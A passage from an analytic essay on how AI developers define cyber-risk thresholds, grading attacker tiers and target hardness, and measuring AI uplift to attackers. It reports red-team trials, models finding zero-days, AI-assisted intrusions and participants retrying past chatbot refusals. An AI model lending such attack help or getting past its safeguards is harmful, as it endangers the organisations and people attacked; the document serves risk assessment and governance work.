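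The wording also mixes how hard a target is to attack with how important it is. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" describes the difficulty of the attack and "critical" describes the damage if the system fails. Magic and Microsoft refer to critical infrastructure without saying how well defended it is. G42's threshold covers automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage, so it restricts targets only by the potential damage.

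Software and organisations are hard to attack for different reasons. A browser is hard to attack if its makers have removed most of its flaws, but a company's network also needs someone to notice intruders. Meta has separate thresholds for the two. Cyber 2, the software threshold, covers finding and exploiting zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, where human expert teams would need a month or more on average. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either a zero-day criterion or an attack-campaign criterion.

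The word "hardened" could equally describe software or a bank with a security team on duty, which affects what counts as evidence. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a news report from November 2026, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. These results are impressive evidence about hardened software but only indirect evidence about such a bank.

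OpenAI's High threshold may not strictly require a reasonably hardened target. It covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, "including by" automating attacks on such targets or automating the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities. Read literally, those are examples, so a model that let one criminal attack soft targets a hundred times faster might also qualify, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

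### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on added harm

A company can base its threshold on what a model can do or on how much harm the model would add. OpenAI bases its threshold on ability, which its testers can look for before release. Google DeepMind comes closer to using added harm, since its level requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

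Suppose a model can break into reasonably hardened company networks by itself, but each break-in uses $50,000 of computing and earns a criminal only $20,000. The model has the ability that OpenAI describes at High, though it may add little harm because criminals have little reason to use it. Suppose a second model can't defeat a well-run network, but helps each of 10,000 petty criminals rob five more small firms a year, taking $20,000 from each firm. The extra losses come to $1 billion a year. This model might miss OpenAI's High level while adding far more harm, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether thousands of small thefts amount to "high impact" attacks at "severe scale".

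A threshold on ability fits the grid easily, since a company can name a cell and test for it. For a threshold on harm, the company has to add up many cells, accounting for how many attackers are in each row and what the targets are worth. A later section sets out the expected-harm calculation this requires.

The labels "capability" and "outcome" don't divide the companies cleanly. The Frontier Model Forum classes Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues class it as outcome-based. Meta is the only company the Forum puts in the outcome category, but the outcome in Cyber 1 is a successful break-in, which is almost the same as a capability. Only Meta's Cyber 3 defines an outcome as damage to people. It covers widespread economic loss from long-running automated scams, which target people rather than computers.

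Google DeepMind compares the harm from cyberattacks, as from biological weapons, with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses a baseline when it chooses which kinds of danger to track, but not in its High and Critical thresholds. To be tracked, a danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

In OpenAI's two documents, the cyber ability that defines a threshold is only loosely connected to the level of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. Its financial bar is at least a hundred times lower, yet its top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition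 almost word for word. OpenAI explains that the two documents may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Even so, it evidently did not derive the cyber wording from a harm figure, because a change that large should have moved the threshold.

### What the Frontier Model Forum says its members agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's report, based on discussions among experts at its member firms, describes agreement that two kinds of model call for extra safeguards. One significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other can run an attack from start to finish without human help, which would let attackers work continuously against many targets at once.

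The Forum also reports that almost all current thresholds focus on closing the gap between people with limited training and specialists. The published wording only partly supports this, because Amazon and Microsoft are the only two of the six companies in the Forum's table that mention the attacker's skill. The experts who took part in the discussions may well agree on this focus, but an outsider could not use OpenAI's or Meta's thresholds to hold either company to a promise about novices.

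Companies agree more about zero-days. Nearly all of them treat the ability to find zero-days as a major marker, and only Google DeepMind's short sentence in the Forum's table omits it. Jackson and colleagues think this emphasis on new techniques is too narrow because it can divert attention from ordinary attacks that AI makes cheaper or more common. The firewall campaign of early 2026, which needed no zero-day, supports their view.

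The Forum leaves several questions open, including how much evidence a company needs before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, and whether to count uplift across a whole population of novices or only what one attacker could achieve. To decide which models to examine, it suggests starting with the amount of computing used in training, then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its general abilities have changed materially. This filter is practical, but a company that always used its previous model as the reference would again miss a series of small gains that add up to a material change.

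### Changes during 2026

Anthropic made the clearest change, in February. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, for instance by discovering chains of zero-days or running intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic said the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. As Anterola and colleagues report, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but under that policy no test result commits it to adding safeguards. The Forum's report, dated 13 February, still lists the older wording.

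Anthropic does have a cyber scale in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Jackson and colleagues note that the framework sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers. The factors they highlight are novelty, persistence and the extent of automation, which describe the attack but not who is behind it or how well the victim is protected.

OpenAI has changed its wording less than its practice. In April 2025 it expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI repeated the 2025 definition and said it could not rule out that its Astra model met that definition. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising the revision. By 1 September OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra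 at Critical.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that decision in looser terms than the definition. The definition describes a model that finds and develops zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". The explanation refers to "many well-protected systems" and a model that works "without a person guiding each step". It omits the severity levels and the word "critical", and it seems to allow occasional human help. This may just be plain language for a general audience. But if OpenAI now understands Critical in this looser sense, the threshold is easier to cross than the framework suggests, which would be a change toward caution.

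Most of the announced changes are to safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. One of the August changes, however, adds a new kind of trigger by requiring extra monitoring for certain training runs and tests of any model "of Sol capability or higher", meaning OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can apply a comparison with a named model more easily than "reasonably hardened", but it doesn't help outsiders who cannot run the comparison.

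### Judgement and audit

The developers have serious reasons for keeping their wording loose. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that security changes continuously as people find new flaws and fix old ones, so a technique that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later. A fixed list of protections would go out of date. Defenders also use the same abilities as attackers, for example to find and repair flaws, so companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding how to respond.

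OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but it decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Judgment can also make a company more careful. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra in August.

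The critics object that outsiders can't tell whether a company's judgement is careful or just convenient. Jackson and colleagues argue that words such as "meaningful" and "material" allow a threshold to shift as models improve. They also criticise the yes-or-no form of most thresholds, since companies generally don't state how often an attack must succeed, and Magic's "substantial chance" is about the closest any of them comes to doing so.

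*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI concedes that giving companies discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, and that low scores are natural in a young field. But it concludes that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to holding them to account. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain the low scores.

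Some companies have used numbers in their thresholds. Magic's threshold covers the student with $1 million and also a tenfold cut in what it costs a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Numbers alone aren't enough, because an auditor checking Magic's tenfold cut would need to know what a zero-day cost before the model, and much of that market is secret.

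The developers' reasons mainly support using judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and are weaker as reasons for leaving the threshold's terms undefined. A company could publish a dated list of the protections that make a network "reasonably hardened", revise it every year, and still use judgement to decide whether its model can defeat such a network. An auditor would then at least know what the company was judging its model against.

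The law gives companies little reason to specify an attacker, a security level and a success rate in their thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but according to SaferAI it is unclear what counts as a violation. Specifying them would make a violation much easier to prove.

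## Grading the attackers

Most published thresholds leave the attacker vague, so a grid first needs attacker rows that different people would use in the same way. RAND defines each tier by resources such as people, time, money and a starting position. Some companies instead describe a person, such as Amazon's "moderately skilled actor". Laboratories that evaluate security products add up points for the time, skill and other things an attack takes.

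Tiers that describe a person are the easiest to test, because researchers can recruit people who fit the description. But evaluators can interpret the description differently. One may take "moderately skilled" to mean a computer science student, and another a professional who breaks into networks for a living, so they would measure different amounts of uplift from the same model. RAND's bundles are more definite, but real attackers don't always match them. Magic's student, with a beginner's skill and $1 million of computing, fits no tier. A points system avoids this problem because it scores each resource separately.

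### Points for attack potential

The most developed points system belongs to the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under its evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the scores. The total is the attack potential, the effort needed to create and carry out the attack.

| Factor | Points |
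|---|---|
| **Time**, from looking for the weakness to finishing the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| **Expertise** in the technology and in methods of attack | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public 0; restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3; sensitive (known only to certain teams at the maker) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
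| **Window of opportunity**, meaning access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; under a day and under 10 copies 1; under a month and under 100 copies 4; a month or more, or 100 copies or more, 10 |
| **Equipment** | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. If a maker claims that its product resists attackers of High potential, the product fails if an evaluator finds a working attack that scores 21 points.

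The manual works through an attack on a terminal that asks for a number of at least four digits, with no digit repeated and no simple sequences. If the user picks only four digits, there are 5,026 possible numbers. The terminal's lockout limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the number takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do that within days and without special equipment, so the attack scores 1.

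This is still the current edition. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) uses it as the base text and, among many small corrections, fixes references that gave evaluators the wrong clause for these rules.

### One attack scored twice

Suppose an attacker wants to find an unknown flaw in a widely sold file-transfer program and write code that exploits it. The estimates below are invented for illustration.

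| Factor | Without AI | Points | With an AI agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 7 | One week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Under a day | 1 | Under a day | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: extensive attack programs written for the job | 4 | Standard: a commercial AI service | 0 |
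| **Total** | **Moderate** | **18** | **Basic** | **5** |

The attack drops two bands, from Moderate to Basic, but the result depends partly on how the evaluator classes the model. A commercial AI service counts as standard equipment because anyone can buy it. But the Common Criteria treat equipment as bespoke if its maker controls who can have it. That would have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected companies, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. With a model like that, the total is 12, which is in the Enhanced-Basic band. If the developer then released the model to everyone, the attack would drop to Basic even though the model's abilities had not changed.

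AI makes much less difference to an attack on an encryption device locked in a bank's machine room. Suppose this attack takes two months, an expert, confidential design documents, a month of physical access and specialised laboratory equipment. It scores 7 + 6 + 7 + 10 + 4 = 34. An AI model might cut the time to one month and let a proficient person replace the expert, which would lower the total to 28, still Beyond High.

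The manual says the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adjusts them, for example by treating the copies an attacker needs as a separate factor from the window of opportunity. Points also don't translate into probabilities, so a fall from 18 to 5 doesn't show how much more often the attack would succeed.

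The five factors' omissions are a larger problem for a grid. Several proficient people still count as proficient, so a team of fifty scores the same as a team of five unless it finishes sooner. Money counts only through what it buys, and protection from arrest doesn't count at all. Team size, money and protection from arrest are some of the main differences between a criminal gang and an intelligence agency, so RAND's tiers make better rows. Points are useful for checking a particular attack within a row, and descriptions of people are useful for deciding whom to recruit for a trial.

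### RAND's trial and its rerun

None of these methods settles how to grade an attacker when AI supplies some of the capabilities that define a tier. A novice with an AI model may have access to an expert's skill, so it is no longer obvious which tier he belongs in. RAND's two experiments give the most direct evidence of how much of that capability AI now supplies.

In the randomised trial, where novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack chain, the participants with AI used chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to get started, more than a steady boost at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with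 AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither speedup was statistically significant.

If that pattern is real, the chatbots of 2025 mainly added people to the bottom tier and did little to move anyone above it. Half of the participants with AI also had a request refused by the models' safeguards, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up attempts.

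For the rerun, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. RAND had allowed the human participants eight hours. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

An OC1 attacker has up to $1,000, enough to run the full set about fifty times. RAND published the trial in late May 2026, and models available in April could do everything the trial's participants had failed to do.

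The rerun, however, included no novices. RAND infers from the simple prompts that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result. That seems likely, but some beginners may give up or misread what the agent reports. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. The targets were also passive, so the result shows what AI can replace only when no one is actively defending the target.

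### Which parts of a tier AI can replace

RAND's tiers combine several kinds of resource, and AI affects them unequally.

| Resource | Can AI replace it? |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Largely, for work on software and networks |
| Labour | Largely, though people still direct most operations |
| Time | Partly: the work goes faster, the waiting doesn't |
| Money | Partly: skilled work gets cheaper, but computing costs money |
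| Infrastructure | Tools, yes; servers and access built up over years, no |
| Insider access | No, though AI can help an outsider get hired |
| Legal cover | No, though AI can make attackers harder to identify |
| Physical operations and interception | No |

**Expertise.** Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had large strategic effects, and that AI will contribute mainly by relieving this shortage. The rerun supports him at the lower end of the scale. At the upper end, CSIS reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, so AI may also be able to replace some of the skill that used to set the strongest teams apart. But a model can't supply secret knowledge of a particular target that nobody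 has published or leaked.

**Labour and time.** A single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 using Claude Code and ChatGPT. The AI tools automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers, which would once have taken a team. CSIS stresses that the operator still directed every stage himself. Automation doesn't shorten every operation, because an attacker may still have to wait for an employee to open an email, or stay hidden in a network for months until something worth stealing arrives.

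**Money and infrastructure.** A few dollars of computing can now do some of the work of hired specialists, so an amateur's $1,000 buys more than it did in 2024. Budgets still matter because a rich attacker can run far more agents at once. An attacker can use AI to write tools, but he still has to rent servers, and AI can't give him the access that an intelligence agency has built up over decades.

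**Insider access.** AI can help an outsider gain insider access by getting hired, though it can't give him an employee's password. CSIS describes how Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group, places remote workers in Western technology companies under false identities. The operators use AI to create fake personas, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the coding work for three or four jobs at once. Once hired, these workers have much the same access as the disgruntled employee in RAND's OC3.

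A state can protect its hackers from arrest, but an AI model can't do that for a criminal. CSIS points out that AI-written code and messages lack the habits and language errors that investigators use to identify a group. This makes criminals harder to identify, but one mistake can still lead to an arrest. A model can help plan physical operations such as wiretaps, break-ins and bribes, but people still have to carry them out.

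AI therefore narrows the gaps between the lower tiers more than those between the upper ones. OC1, OC2 and the outside attackers in OC3 differ mainly in skill, labour, time and money. OC4 and OC5 also have legal cover, interception and physical reach, which AI does not change. Even among the lower tiers, AI narrows the gaps only for some attack vectors. An amateur with an AI agent may match a criminal syndicate at exploiting outdated software, yet be no better than before at bribing an employee, for which RAND scored amateurs 1 and OC3 attackers 4. A claim that AI "turns OC1 into OC3" should therefore specify the attack vector.

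### What banned accounts show about real attackers

Security teams usually judge an attacker's tier from behaviour, such as how many techniques a group uses. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) suggests that this has become much less informative. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

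In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a longer report on the same study, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) note that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques at 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor alone accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

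Counting techniques is an unreliable way to grade attackers. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some attackers whom Anthropic rated low-risk. The group stood out for its scaffolding, which has no entry in ATT&CK. This software around the model let it move from one stage of an attack to the next and choose its own actions.

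The small gap between 16 and 20 techniques probably understates the difference in skill. Anthropic counted only the techniques for which people used its model, and an expert may not need help with half of what they do. The sample was also limited to accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail. Most importantly, Anthropic had no record of what these people could do without AI. A novice who used 16 techniques with Claude might have managed two or twelve alone, and the uplift is the difference between that number and 16.

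The study also found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to less skilled people using AI inside networks they had already entered, for example to find valid accounts, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score, which means the score is not a probability of success. The rise is therefore evidence that attackers are using AI for more serious work, and weaker evidence that more of their attacks succeed.

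### Which tier gains most

Novices had the larger gains in RAND's trial, but many analysts expect attackers in the middle of the scale to benefit most. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced attackers, such as the ransomware group Akira and some North Korean groups, are "highly likely to benefit the most". These groups know enough to check and use what a model produces, but used to lack the people to work quickly and on a large scale.

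CSIS argues that the groups on either side gain less. Russian and Chinese state hackers have mostly used AI to refine what they could already do. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, built a language model into its LAMEHUG malware, and CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in the malware's effectiveness. At the other end, criminals can buy malware-writing AI for as little as $300, but its output often contains serious errors that unskilled buyers don't notice. Two strains of ransomware shared the same encryption flaws because their makers had used templates from the same AI tool.

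A large hacking competition gives this view some support. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams gained a lot from using agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Hack The Box was reporting on its own event.

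The argument that middle-tier attackers gain most depends on people having to check the model's work. A novice is stuck if the code a chatbot gives him fails. An agent can run the code, read the error and try again, which is probably why RAND's rerun went so differently from its trial. CSIS, writing as Mythos Preview was appearing, treated autonomous attacks as still largely an aspiration. As agents improve, the need for a skilled checker should shrink and the largest gains may shift to lower tiers, at least against undefended targets.

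How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the target. A criminal group can usually break into an out-of-date server without AI, so only the novice has much to gain there. Against a well-run company, the novice may still fail with AI while the criminal group starts to succeed. CrowdStrike's assessment and RAND's trial could both be right, because the attackers in each faced targets at different security levels.

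### Fixing the tiers at a dated baseline

Attacker tiers should stay fixed even as AI changes what attackers in each tier can do. Each tier should describe what an attacker could bring to an operation on a stated date without generative AI. OC1, for example, might be one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000, using hacking tools that were public on 1 January 2024 but no AI. Fixing the date keeps the tier from changing as ordinary hacking tools improve, and excluding AI keeps models already on sale from counting as part of the attacker's own ability.

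The main reason is that moving people between tiers as AI improves their performance hides the uplift. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance against a well-run company without AI and a 45% chance with it, and that a criminal syndicate has a 45% chance without AI. An analyst who grades people by current performance will move the novice into OC3, the syndicate's tier. He now matches that tier's baseline, so the analyst records no uplift, although the model has made him nine times as likely to succeed. With fixed tiers, the novice stays in OC1 and the analyst records a gain of 40 percentage points.

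Fixed tiers also last longer than scales that refer to AI, because a definition such as "a person with $1,000 and several days" doesn't need rewriting after each AI release. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, an attempt to say which kinds of AI would matter for cybersecurity, used three levels: GPT-4, agentic AI and AGI, meaning AI as capable as a typical human expert at most tasks. Its May 2025 update said that agentic systems capable of a major impact on cybersecurity did not yet exist. Less than a year later, RAND was running its challenges on a commercial agent.

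In product certification, an attack's score should fall when AI makes the attack easier, because a buyer wants to know whether the product is safe today. Under the Common Criteria, for example, evaluators of products built from already evaluated parts reassess an old weakness if new technology has made it significantly easier to exploit. Measuring uplift also requires the old score, for comparison.

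One serious objection to fixing the tiers is that the baseline will become impossible to observe. Within a few years, researchers may struggle to find beginners who have never learned from an AI model, and people used to working with AI may do unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate the uplift. A partial remedy is to measure the baseline once and keep it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and describe emerging solutions that include standardised task libraries and versioned test infrastructure. RAND's rerun already reused a baseline in roughly this way, comparing new agents with human results from the earlier trial. But stored results also become outdated, because a flaw that was obscure in 2025 may have a published solution by 2027.

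A company might object that gains measured against a fixed baseline include help that is already available elsewhere. If five rival models can raise a novice's success rate from 5% to 45%, a sixth that does the same adds little danger but would still cross the threshold. That matters when deciding what the company should do next, but it is a weak reason to move the tiers. The company can report both the total gain over the fixed baseline and the part its own model adds to what others already offer. A regulator can then see that the danger is high even if no single release caused much of it.

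The hardest objection to answer is about the number of attackers. To estimate total harm, an analyst needs to know how many people are in each tier, but current incident reports describe attackers who already use AI. Anthropic's data suggest that these attackers' behavior doesn't show which tier they would be in without it. Analysts would have to rely on counts from before AI tools became common, or classify groups by resources AI can't replace, such as state protection or a physical presence in the target's country. Classifying groups by resources would separate OC4 from OC3 reasonably well, but would do little to separate OC1 from OC2.

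The date used to fix the tiers can still change. Statisticians update the base year of a price index from time to time, and publish the old and new series side by side for a while so that readers can connect them. Whoever maintains a grid could similarly test one model against both baselines whenever the date changes. This would prevent a company from making its model look safer just by adopting a newer baseline.

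## Grading the targets

The grid's columns need hardness grades as stable as the attacker tiers. These grades should depend on something an outsider can observe about a target, such as a hospital or a bank, and not on how much damage a break-in would do. Security specialists grade targets in four main ways.

| Method | What it measures | Who checks | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker resisted**: RAND's levels, the industrial standard IEC 62443 | The strongest attacker the defence should stop | Certifiers for industrial products; usually the company itself for RAND's levels | The grade assumes the result that a grid is meant to measure |
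| **Controls installed**: the US defence department's CMMC, zero-trust stages | Which protections exist | The owner, an accredited assessor or the government | A protection can exist and still be weak |
| **Effort to break in**: burglary ratings for safes | Working time with specified tools | A testing laboratory | New tools shorten the time |
| **Active defenders** | Whether people notice an attack and respond in time | Hired attackers, in an exercise | A team can be present but too slow |

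### IEC 62443 and its four levels

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power stations and railway signals. Its grades are also called security levels, so this section calls them "IEC levels" to distinguish them from RAND's SL1 to SL5. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives the definitions. *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (ISASecure, 2024) counts the requirements at each level across all four component types (embedded devices such as controllers, network devices, host devices and software). Some requirements apply to only one type, so a single controller has to meet fewer than the totals below.

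| IEC level | Protects against | Requirements, all component types |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Casual or accidental misuse | 50 |
| **2** | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation | 93 |
| **3** | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation | 116 |
| **4** | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | 122 |

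The IEC level numbers don't match RAND's. RAND's SL1 should stop an amateur who attacks on purpose, while IEC level 1 does not address intentional attacks. A component at IEC level 1 may let a whole shift share one account and leave remote sessions open indefinitely. ISASecure, an industry certification programme, therefore recommends level 2 as the minimum. The last step, from attackers with moderate resources to those with extended resources, adds six requirements. The count doesn't measure how demanding each requirement is, but six is a small addition for defending against a much stronger attacker.

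Two features of IEC 62443 could be used in a hardness scale. The standard grades seven areas separately, including user identification, system integrity and data confidentiality, so one part of a plant can be at level 3 for integrity and level 1 for confidentiality. It also distinguishes the level a system needs (target), the level its products could reach if configured correctly (capability), and the level the installed system reaches (achieved), which is the only one of the three that describes hardness.

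A product certificate shows the security level a product is capable of. A guideline to the standard, issued by the German technical publisher VDE Verlag, explains how the achieved level can be lower. The manufacturer may build fixed passwords into the product, the installer may forget to remove temporary accounts, and the owner may leave a former employee's account active.

### The circularity problem

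Suppose a company calls itself SL3 and a criminal syndicate, an OC3 attacker, breaks in. Either SL3 does not stop OC3, or the company was never at SL3. If "SL3" means "stops OC3", only the second conclusion is possible. No break-in could then count as evidence against the diagonal, because each one would only show that the victim was at a lower level.

Grading targets by outcome makes the grid useless for measuring how much AI helps attackers. Suppose 100 companies have identical protections on paper, and syndicates can break into 10 of them without a new AI model and 60 with it. Grading by outcome puts 90 companies at SL3 before the model and 40 after it. Every company graded SL3 still keeps the syndicates out, so the cell for OC3 against SL3 doesn't change. Grading by protections keeps all 100 companies in one column and shows the syndicates' success rate rising from 10% to 60%. Regrading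 targets hides uplift in the same way that promoting a novice to a higher attacker tier does.

RAND's lists of measures offer a solution, since an auditor can check whether a company has installed them. But some developers commit only to the outcome the measures are meant to achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a footnote in which Google DeepMind aligns its security levels with RAND's "security goals and principles" and not with the concrete measures. This lets the company choose how to protect its models, but it leaves outsiders with no observable basis for placing the company in a column.

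The circularity is harmless when an owner is choosing a defence. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) describes a German method for signalling systems. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attacker the system must withstand, score that attacker's resources and know-how, and read off the IEC level. An attacker with common knowledge and few resources leads to level 2, but moderate resources raise it to level 3 because he could use the money to acquire skills. The method assumes that level x is enough to ward off an attacker of grade x, an assumption that an AI threshold has to test.

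A scale based on attackers' performance can still make testable predictions if one group of attackers sets the grades and another group tests them. For example, researchers could have professional testers attack fifty company networks without AI, rank the networks by how long each took to breach, and then check whether the ranking predicts how novices with AI perform.

### Criticism of the IEC levels, and the replies

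*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) argues that the IEC's terms for attackers are too vague to apply. Its example is a teenager who plays capture-the-flag games and has a few weeks to spare, free software tools and an encyclopaedia-level grasp of a common industrial protocol. She could break many proprietary extensions of that protocol, but it is unclear whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker. A grade may therefore depend more on the auditor's expectations than on the product.

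They also point out that each level keeps the requirements of the one below. A login check that an auditor accepted as protection against accidental misuse at level 1 can therefore count towards protection against a state at level 4. The auditor is unlikely to examine it again.

Other critics want to define the levels by risk instead of by attacker. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* objects that attacker-based levels are hard to compare with the other risks a company spends money on, and says many corporations grade by consequence instead, with a nuisance alarm as the lowest grade. Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, by an early reviewer of the standard, describes how experts drew up four new definitions, two of them based on risk. Most agreed that the existing definitions needed revising, and there was a clear preference for risk reduction, but a representative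 of the IEC, the international body that publishes the standard, was reluctant to support so large a change.

The standard's defenders can reply that it already considers risk. IEC explains that owners set target levels after a threat and risk assessment of each part of the system. The committee has also been working on a second edition of the part of the standard that defines system levels. Waterfall Security advertised an interview with the committee's co-chair about making the levels risk-based, and Play Podcasts dates the interview to March 2022.

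Risk-based levels are probably an improvement for an owner deciding what to spend, but they would be worse for a two-axis grid. Under an earlier draft, an owner would have scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them, divided by 4, subtracted a quarter, rounded down and capped the answer at 4. A system with likelihood 4 and impact 4 scores 16 and needs level 3. An identical system with likelihood 4 and impact 2 scores 8 and needs level 1. The two systems are equally hard to break into, but the formula gives them different levels because a breach of one would have a greater impact.

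The draft failed its vote. Braband gives several reasons for rejecting it, including that it contradicts the attacker-based definitions elsewhere in the standard. Multiplying the scores is also meaningless because they only rank things, and an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2. Two dangers can get the same product even though their real risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

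The reviewer writing in Industrial Cyber proposes a measure closer to what a grid needs, the probability that a defence fails if someone attacks it. Analysts can estimate this by running a library of known attack methods against a model of the defences. They don't need to know how often attacks happen, which helps because attacks on industrial plants are rare. But an AI model that finds zero-days would be dangerous because of methods that aren't in the library.

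### Controls installed

Grading a target by its controls avoids the circularity because the grade doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a large example. Contractors at Level 1 meet 15 basic requirements and assess themselves every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements, which an accredited outside assessor checks every three years for most contracts that need it. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government staff check. Under this scheme, researchers could test the claim that a criminal syndicate would fail against a Level 2 contractor and find it false.

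The defence department assigns CMMC levels by the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles, so the required level reflects importance. The assessment covers only the systems that hold or protect that information, so a firm can keep defence drawings in a small, well-protected network and run the rest of its business on much weaker systems.

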